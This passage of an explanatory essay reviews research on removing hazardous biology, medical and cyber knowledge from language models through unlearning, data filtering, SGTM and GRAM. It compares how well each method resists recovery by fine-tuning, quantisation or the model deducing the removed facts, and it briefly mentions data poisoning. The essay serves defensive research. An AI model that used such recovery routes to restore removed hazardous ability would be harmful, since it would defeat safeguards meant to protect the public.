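| Labelled as other subjects | Switches off the reserved parameters | Ordinary |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Trains as usual | Both |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Because the model has been trained to work without them, its other abilities should mostly survive. The developer can also keep the complete version for approved users, so one training run produces two models.

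The method's main attraction is that it should help even with hazardous text that the labelling misses. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject should change them more than it changes the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Even with all masking turned off, Spanish text produced larger updates, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved parameters than in the ordinary ones.

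They measure the knowledge that still escapes as leakage. First they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, which showed how good a model becomes after seeing a given number of Spanish tokens. They could then convert an SGTM model's performance in Spanish into an equivalent number of tokens:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (Spanish tokens that the labelling missed)

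In one run on a 64M-parameter model, the labelling missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144M tokens. After the reserved parameters were deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage was therefore about 0.7% (0.965M/144M). Under data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

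For the 64M model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the labelling missed up to 40% of the Spanish. From 8M to 64M parameters, larger models consistently leaked less. Shilov and colleagues reserved the same number of heads and units at every size, so the improvement can't come from a larger reserved area.

The trend is less reassuring in absolute terms. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so at the same miss rate the 64M model saw about eight times as many unlabelled Spanish tokens as the 8M one. If leakage fell by less than a factor of eight, the larger model still absorbed the equivalent of more Spanish text. The researchers also acknowledge that 64M parameters is tiny.

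### SGTM on Wikipedia

In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained 254M-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, mistakes included. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model:

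| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 50 | 13M |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85M |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92M |
| SGTM | 350 | 92M |

Undoing SGTM took seven times as many steps as undoing RMU and the same number as undoing the strict filter. SGTM also preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but it needed about 5% to 6% more compute for the same general performance.

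The SGTM model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so part of its resistance may come from being a weaker model overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models from earlier in training, when they predicted ordinary text as poorly as the SGTM model. In the later stages of fine-tuning, SGTM and the weak filter converged. SGTM therefore seems to protect about as well as filtering, but no better, against an attacker who keeps training. Its advantages are that it copes better with missed labels and does less damage to knowledge of related subjects.

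The researchers call these experiments a proof of concept. Biology made up nearly 4% of the Wikipedia text, which is probably far more than the share of truly hazardous material in a normal training set. Their models were also too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the evidence is limited to how well the models predict text. Developers have to build SGTM into pretraining, so it can't help with an existing model.

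### Data filtering at 6.9B

Filtering the training data has the best evidence from a reasonably large model trained from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the documents passed without further checks. The developer could either drop the rest or check them with a small classifier, which took less than 1% of the training compute.

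The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300M tokens of biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, outperforming earlier safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, but it didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, as expected if the knowledge had been removed.

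The comparison has limits. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so there was less knowledge to keep out than in a leading 7B model. The 300M fine-tuning tokens were also only about 0.05% of the 550B tokens used to train the models. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tested one of the filtered models, which also passed the 60% target with a suitable learning rate, though later than any of the unlearned Llama models.

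Fine-tuning on WMDP questions may itself have taught the model enough to pass, and for that reason the result doesn't mean that the filter left hidden knowledge behind. Even the unfiltered model learned only at the higher learning rates, so some of the delay probably had nothing to do with filtering. Filtering increases the training needed to teach a model biology, but it was never meant to make that impossible. Because all of O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9B parameters, their results can't show whether the extra training needed grows or shrinks with model size.

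### Filtering from 61M to 1.8B

Rathi and Radford provide the trend, using medicine as the unwanted subject. They express the effect of filtering as a slowdown. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to match it on medicine)

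At 1.8B parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for filtering whole documents and over 7,000-fold for token filtering, which replaces individual medical tokens. Both figures rose with model size. Token filtering does better because it can remove medical passages from documents about other things while keeping the harmless text around them. At 521M parameters, models trained with token filtering consistently lost less knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

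The 7,000-fold slowdown is extrapolated from well outside the measured range. Pretraining compute in this series grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a slowdown that large makes the 1.8B model equivalent to an unfiltered model of about 21M parameters, and the smallest model in the series had 61M. The document-filtering figure is more reliable because it corresponds to a model of about 330M parameters, which is within the measured range.

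Prediction loss can also exaggerate how much a model has forgotten. A model that is never trained to produce medical words may give all of them tiny probabilities, which raises the loss sharply. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the overall score of each token before measuring the loss. Rathi and Radford accept that the measure favours token filtering, and they also gave their 1.8B models medical exams. All the filtered models, including those trained with document filtering, scored around chance on two of the exams. This confirms that filtering has a large effect, but it can't confirm that token filtering is hundreds of times stronger than document filtering.

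### Whether larger models need more accurate filters

Shilov and colleagues argue that filtering gets harder as models grow. They cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to teach a model an unwanted behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If hazardous documents that a filter misses work the same way, the filter must miss a smaller share of them in a larger dataset to give the same protection. But Rathi and Radford found filtering more effective in larger models, even though their classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens.

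A made-up example illustrates the poisoning argument. Suppose a model of any size needs 50 mentions of a certain fact to learn it. In a dataset with 1,000 mentions, a filter that misses 1% lets through ten, which is too few. A dataset ten times larger has 10,000 mentions, so the same filter lets through 100, which is enough. To keep the number at ten, the filter would have to miss only 0.1%.

Neither side tested the other's claim. Shilov and colleagues didn't train filtered models of several sizes to see whether the protection weakened. The poisoning result concerns documents written to teach one specific behaviour, and ordinary text that slips past a filter may teach a whole subject much less efficiently. Rathi and Radford compared how well filtered and unfiltered models of the same size predict medical text on average, and an average could hide a few dangerous facts that a filtered model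 had learned perfectly.

The two claims are also compatible because one concerns relative knowledge and the other absolute knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models still got better at predicting medical text, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. Compute rises about 900-fold between 61M and 1.8B parameters, so the slowdown would have to rise by the same factor to keep medical knowledge constant. A larger filtered model can therefore be further behind its unfiltered equivalent and still know more medicine than a smaller filtered model. Absolute knowledge matters more for misuse, so a developer might need a better filter for a larger model even though filtering gets stronger with size by Rathi and Radford's measure.

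Their experiments with bad labels are less reassuring than the main trend. They randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521M parameters on the filtered text. When the labels were good, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their remedy is to filter more aggressively, removing nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. Large enough models can then learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This helps when the classifier is weak, but it makes the models worse at everything else for their size. Random errors may also be less harmful than real ones, since a real classifier could miss the same specialised topic every time.

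Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, so filtering would become more effective with model size up to a point and then less effective. They call for experiments beyond 7B parameters. An informative experiment would keep the filter's miss rate fixed across model sizes, count how many mentions of each fact get through, and test the facts one by one. If larger models need the same number of mentions to learn a fact, or fewer, the poisoning argument applies to ordinary knowledge and filters will have to improve as datasets grow. SGTM would then become more attractive, provided its leakage stays low far above 64M parameters.

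## What a test on a small model can show about a large one

Suppose researchers make a 7B model unlearn hazardous biology, its WMDP accuracy falls to 26%, and a developer concludes that the same method would make a 120B model safe to publish. The developer is relying on four premises:

1. The method lowers the small model's score.
2. The lower score means that the small model has lost the knowledge.
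3. The same procedure has the same effect on the large model.
4. The test measures the ability that makes the large model hazardous.

The first premise is easy to check. Recovery tests have mostly contradicted the second for unlearning after pretraining, though data filtering has done much better in these tests. Even if a method truly removed knowledge from the 7B model, that would be little evidence about the 120B model unless the last two premises also held.

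### Whether the same procedure works at a larger size

"The same procedure" can mean the same settings or the same way of finding settings. Settings chosen for one model often fail on another, as when RMU with Zephyr-7B's values did almost nothing to a 32B model. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with unlearning methods that train the weights. In its example, finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and moving to another dataset or model took another six.

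Tuning is slow because the training loss does not reliably show how well unlearning is working. When Yang and colleagues unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors from a 1B Llama model, the loss moved steadily in one direction, but the balance between forgetting and retained ability first improved and then got worse. A developer therefore has to train many versions and test each one. A single NPO run took 20 minutes on the 1B model and 31 minutes on a 3B one, while a quick test took a few seconds. Yang and colleagues made the search 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient by blending the weights of the original model and two unlearned versions, testing the blends and keeping the best. They tried this on models of up to 8B parameters.

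Researchers can run fewer trials on a large model because each one takes more compute. If they try 30 settings on a model with 1B parameters and three on one with 70B, unlearning will probably look harder on the larger model even if it isn't.

People often compress large models to run them on cheaper hardware, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under this compression. A test on a small model at full precision is therefore a poor way to predict whether unlearning will work in a large model that people will run compressed.

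Models from different families also differ in their training history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the result of efficient, "local" unlearning methods depends on this history, and that such methods can't reliably reproduce a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Two models of the same size with the same test scores could therefore respond differently to the same unlearning. This is another reason not to attribute the differences in Wang and colleagues' results to size, since their four models came from different developers.

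Using one family solves that problem but usually leaves only a few sizes. Suppose four models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters have scores after unlearning that lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size, with a typical scatter of two points. Extending the line to 70B gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way. If the line predicts a score of 30% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the 70B model could have forgotten everything or could score 46%. That margin also assumes that the line stays straight up to 70B, ten times the size of the largest model tested, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend for filtering might reverse.

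### Models too small to know the material

A model that never learned the material can't show whether a method removes it. If a 100M-parameter model scores 25% on WMDP both before and after unlearning, the method appears to have worked, but it had nothing to remove. This is a floor effect, in which a score starts too close to its minimum to fall further.

Rathi and Radford had this problem with their medical exams, which were uninformative below 1.8B parameters even for unfiltered models. In early experiments, 1.8B models trained on ordinary web text also did poorly on the relevant tests, so the researchers switched to educational web pages.

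Results can also mislead when a small model starts only slightly above guessing. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Phi-1.5 began about 8 points above guessing in cybersecurity, and Yi-34B began about 50 points above in biology. Removing half of each margin would lower Phi-1.5's score by about 4 points and Yi-34B's by about 25. A real 4-point drop could easily be missed because it is smaller than the spurious rise in Phi-1.5's score after gradient difference.

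When small models all score near chance on a test, the test can also hide differences between methods. Rathi and Radford's filtered 1.8B models all scored around chance on two medical exams, so the exams couldn't rank the filters. The researchers also had the models write answers to common consumer health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged. Answers from models trained with token filtering were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering reduced correctness less.

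Researchers can avoid the floor effect by measuring how well a model predicts text, or by teaching every model some invented facts. Both methods work on small models, but they are less direct measures of a model's ability to help with a weapon. Small models therefore give clear results on tests of simple knowledge but very noisy results on tests of expert knowledge.

### The sizes researchers test and the sizes people use

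Zephyr-7B came out in 2023 and is still a standard model for WMDP. Yang and colleagues tested their 2026 method on six Llama and Qwen models for TOFU but only on Zephyr-7B for WMDP. The evidence for another new method, in *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from a 3B Llama. Xiao and colleagues used three models with 8B to 9B parameters. Some work in 2026 used larger models. Wang and colleagues tested Yi-34B. Ataee and Triantafillou tested Qwen3-32B, but they showed mainly that most methods did not work on it at all.

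OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times the size of Zephyr-7B and 3.5 times the size of Yi-34B. The closed models that have caused the most concern are even harder to compare. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and that Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make biological or chemical weapons. Neither company has published these models' parameter counts.

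A deployed model that had gone through unlearning would help show whether results from small models hold for large ones, but the safeguards that developers describe publicly are mostly of other kinds. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training on examples of correct refusals, a fixed reminder of the safety policy placed before API requests, and filters on users' inputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes refusal training and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers also do some basic data filtering. Their sources for this include documents for the open-weight models Gemma and Llama 3.

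These accounts don't show whether any developer has used unlearning on a released model, because companies usually describe their safety training only in outline. Anthropic says it studies filtering instead because removing information after pretraining is "challenging". With existing methods, it can be hard to eliminate the harmful content without damaging other abilities.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a change to pretraining that works much like SGTM but adds a separate group of removable neurons for each dual-use subject. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

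The researchers trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50M to 5B parameters, the largest of which was far bigger than any SGTM model. At every size, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the data, and the difference between models with and without the group grew with size. In a separate experiment on one model, GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas unlearning after training only suppressed the knowledge. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not what a user could do with them. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

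### Whether the test covers the dangerous ability

Developers test their largest models on more than multiple-choice questions like WMDP's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of such tests, covers tests of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down, and open-ended questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports long virology tasks, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials of how much it helped people with a planning task.

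A model can fail WMDP and still do well on some of these, because solving a practical problem depends partly on general reasoning. The recovered models in the 2026 course project showed the reverse, choosing the right letters but giving incoherent explanations. *Forgetting That Sticks* evaluates its method only on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and acknowledges that open-ended formats need further testing.

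The difference between recalling facts and carrying out a task probably matters more in larger models. A 1B model can't carry out a long virology task with or without unlearning, so multiple-choice questions cover most of what it could contribute. In a leading model, recalling facts is only part of the ability. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which often consists of particular facts, from a capability, which arises from many pieces of knowledge working together and is spread more widely through the weights. A method that removes particular facts well might therefore do little to remove a capability.

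### Working out a removed fact

A more capable model might also work out a removed fact from facts it kept. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about an invented family. Unlearning removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father. Under the rules of this invented family, the removed fact can be deduced from those two.

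They say that a method has deeply unlearned a fact only if nobody could deduce it from what remains:

k ∉ Ω(K − U, R)

Here k is the target fact, K is everything the model knew, U is what it has forgotten, R is a set of logical rules and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts. To make Wyatt's relationship to Camila impossible to deduce, the method must also remove at least one of the two supporting facts, and then anything from which that fact can be deduced. Deeply unlearning one fact in the paper's data can require removing more than ten.

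Wu and colleagues tested this with 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on the facts, then unlearned 55 relationships, one at a time. The table gives the share of other facts that each model kept once a method had removed at least 80% of what deep unlearning required. The third method, task vectors, trains a copy of the model until it has memorised the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

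| Method | Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage, but no method deeply unlearned even one fact without losing more than a fifth of the others. The larger models did better, perhaps because they capture the connections between facts more accurately, as Wu and colleagues suggest. But the four models come from three families, and the gain depends on the measure. When the researchers instead held the damage fixed and measured how much the models forgot, task vectors did no better on the Llamas than on the smaller models.

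These scores show what someone could deduce from the surviving facts, not whether the model would deduce it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) offers evidence that models can make such deductions. It fine-tuned models on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the models could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. Models succeeded on a range of tasks, but unreliably, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex structures. We would expect this difference if derivation becomes a bigger problem for unlearning as models grow.

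*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) is more sceptical. It concludes that models have limited ability to combine facts learned in training into a new one when none of those facts are in the prompt. Both papers are from 2024, and models have since become much better at reasoning, so the limits they found may not last.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models can still reliably infer a forgotten fact in several steps if the supporting facts remain, and proposes removing the smallest set of facts that breaks the chain of inference. *REDaCT* (2026) deals with models that write out their reasoning before answering, since a model might reconstruct a forgotten fact in its reasoning even if the final answer leaves it out. In the algorithm experiment described earlier, for 11 of the 20 well-known algorithms, at least one model that had supposedly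 unlearned the algorithm produced it without hints, although leftover memory could explain some of these successes.

How far this applies to weapons is an open question. Barez and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that models might rebuild removed capabilities. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, also lists the recombination of knowledge as an unsolved problem. Some facts, such as an unrecorded birthday, can't be deduced, and the results of many laboratory experiments are hard to predict without doing them. But a model looking for a flaw in a computer program can study the program and test its guesses. Derivation is therefore probably a greater threat to unlearning in cybersecurity than in biology.

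After unlearning, a larger model may still derive a removed fact from its other knowledge. Comparing it with a model that was never trained on the hazardous material doesn't detect this problem, because that model may derive the fact too. An unlearning method could therefore pass this comparison at every model size even if larger models had more hazardous ability in absolute terms.

### Whether failure transfers better than success

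Small models could serve as a screening test, so that a method that fails at 7B isn't tried at 120B. The best argument for this is that a method can work the same way in small and large models. RMU hides knowledge in the same way at every size, and fine-tuning brought back almost all of it in Ataee and Triantafillou's 3B, 7B and 8B models. A larger model has the same weakness, probably holds more hidden knowledge and may learn faster from the same examples. An attacker can also try any other procedure that recovers the small model's knowledge on the larger one.

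But some failures happen because a model is small. A small network may have to use the same weights for hazardous and harmless knowledge, so a method that ruins a small network could work well in a larger one. Among pretraining methods, the SGTM models leaked less as they grew, and aggressive filtering became more attractive in larger models. Rathi and Radford also checked whether a simple classifier could use a filtered model's activations to tell medical text from other text, which would help a developer teach the model to refuse medical questions. The classifier did worse on small models trained with token filtering than on unfiltered ones, but the gap closed as the models grew.

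The value of screening methods on a small model depends on how many good methods fail there. Suppose 10 out of 100 methods would work on a model with 120B parameters. If nine of those ten also pass at 7B, along with 30 of the other 90, a pass raises the chance that a method works at 120B from 10% to 23%, and a failure lowers it to under 2%. A failure is then much more informative than a pass. But if five of the ten good methods fail at 7B because the smaller model has too little capacity, a failure lowers the chance only to about 8%, and screening discards half of the methods that would have worked.

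How much weight a failure in a small model deserves depends on the type of failure. If a competent small model quickly recovers the removed knowledge when fine-tuned on other facts, the method probably won't do better in a larger model unless someone changes how it works. If the small model collapses or the method barely affects it, the cause may be the settings or the model's lack of capacity, so the result is much weaker evidence about a larger model.

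### A decisive experiment

Answering the question requires a family of models that differ only in size and in the amount of training text that goes with it. A research group could pretrain models with 0.5B, 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B and 16B parameters, twice each. One version would train on all the text, and the other would omit a harmless stand-in subject, such as medicine, and serve as the reference model that never trained on that subject. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 12 runs would take about 8 × 10²² operations. By the same estimate, O'Brien and colleagues used about 2 × 10²² to train each of their full 6.9B models, so the whole set would take as much compute as three or four of those. The two 16B runs would account for three-quarters of it.

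Parts of this already exist. O'Brien and colleagues have 6.9B-parameter models trained with and without data filtering, and Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering at seven sizes up to 5B parameters. Researchers could apply ordinary unlearning methods to the unfiltered models in such a series and then try to recover the knowledge. This would answer much of the question at moderate sizes.

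To avoid floor effects, the group should also plant invented facts in the full version's training text, repeating some of them often enough for the 0.5B model to learn. Varying the number of mentions from ten to a thousand would separate the effect of repetition on forgetting from the effect of model size. The facts should be independent of one another and impossible to guess, so that the researchers can fine-tune on half of them and test the models on the other half.

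The researchers would then give each unlearning method the same number of trials at every model size, choosing settings on facts excluded from the final test. Thirty trials of 50M tokens each on the 16B model would take less than half a percent of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size. The researchers should publish the full trade-off between forgetting and damage, then compare versions that have lost the same share of the targeted knowledge and about the same amount of general ability.

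For the recovery test, they would fine-tune the original, unlearned and never-trained models on the same text, trying several learning rates and random seeds. They would record how many tokens each model needs to reach two targets: the score of the original model of the same size, and one fixed score used for every size. The ratio q, which is the unlearned model's tokens divided by the never-trained model's, would show whether unlearning becomes shallower as models grow. The total tokens, compute and money required would show what an attacker needs, and these amounts could fall even if q stayed the same.

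Another group of planted facts would test whether models can derive a removed fact from ones that remain. Both versions of each model would learn two facts that together imply a third, but only the full version would be trained on text stating the third. After applying unlearning to remove the third fact from the full version, the researchers would ask both versions for it and let them reason in writing. If, among the versions never trained on the third fact, larger models answered correctly more often than smaller ones, hazardous ability could return with size even after perfect removal.

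Before testing the 16B model, the group should use the five smaller ones to predict its q and its absolute relearning cost, and publish the predictions with margins of error. If both results fell within narrow margins, developers would have good reason to trust small-model tests of this method up to 16B, and some reason to trust them a little beyond. If the margins were too wide to be useful, or either result fell outside them, developers would have to test the method on the large model itself.
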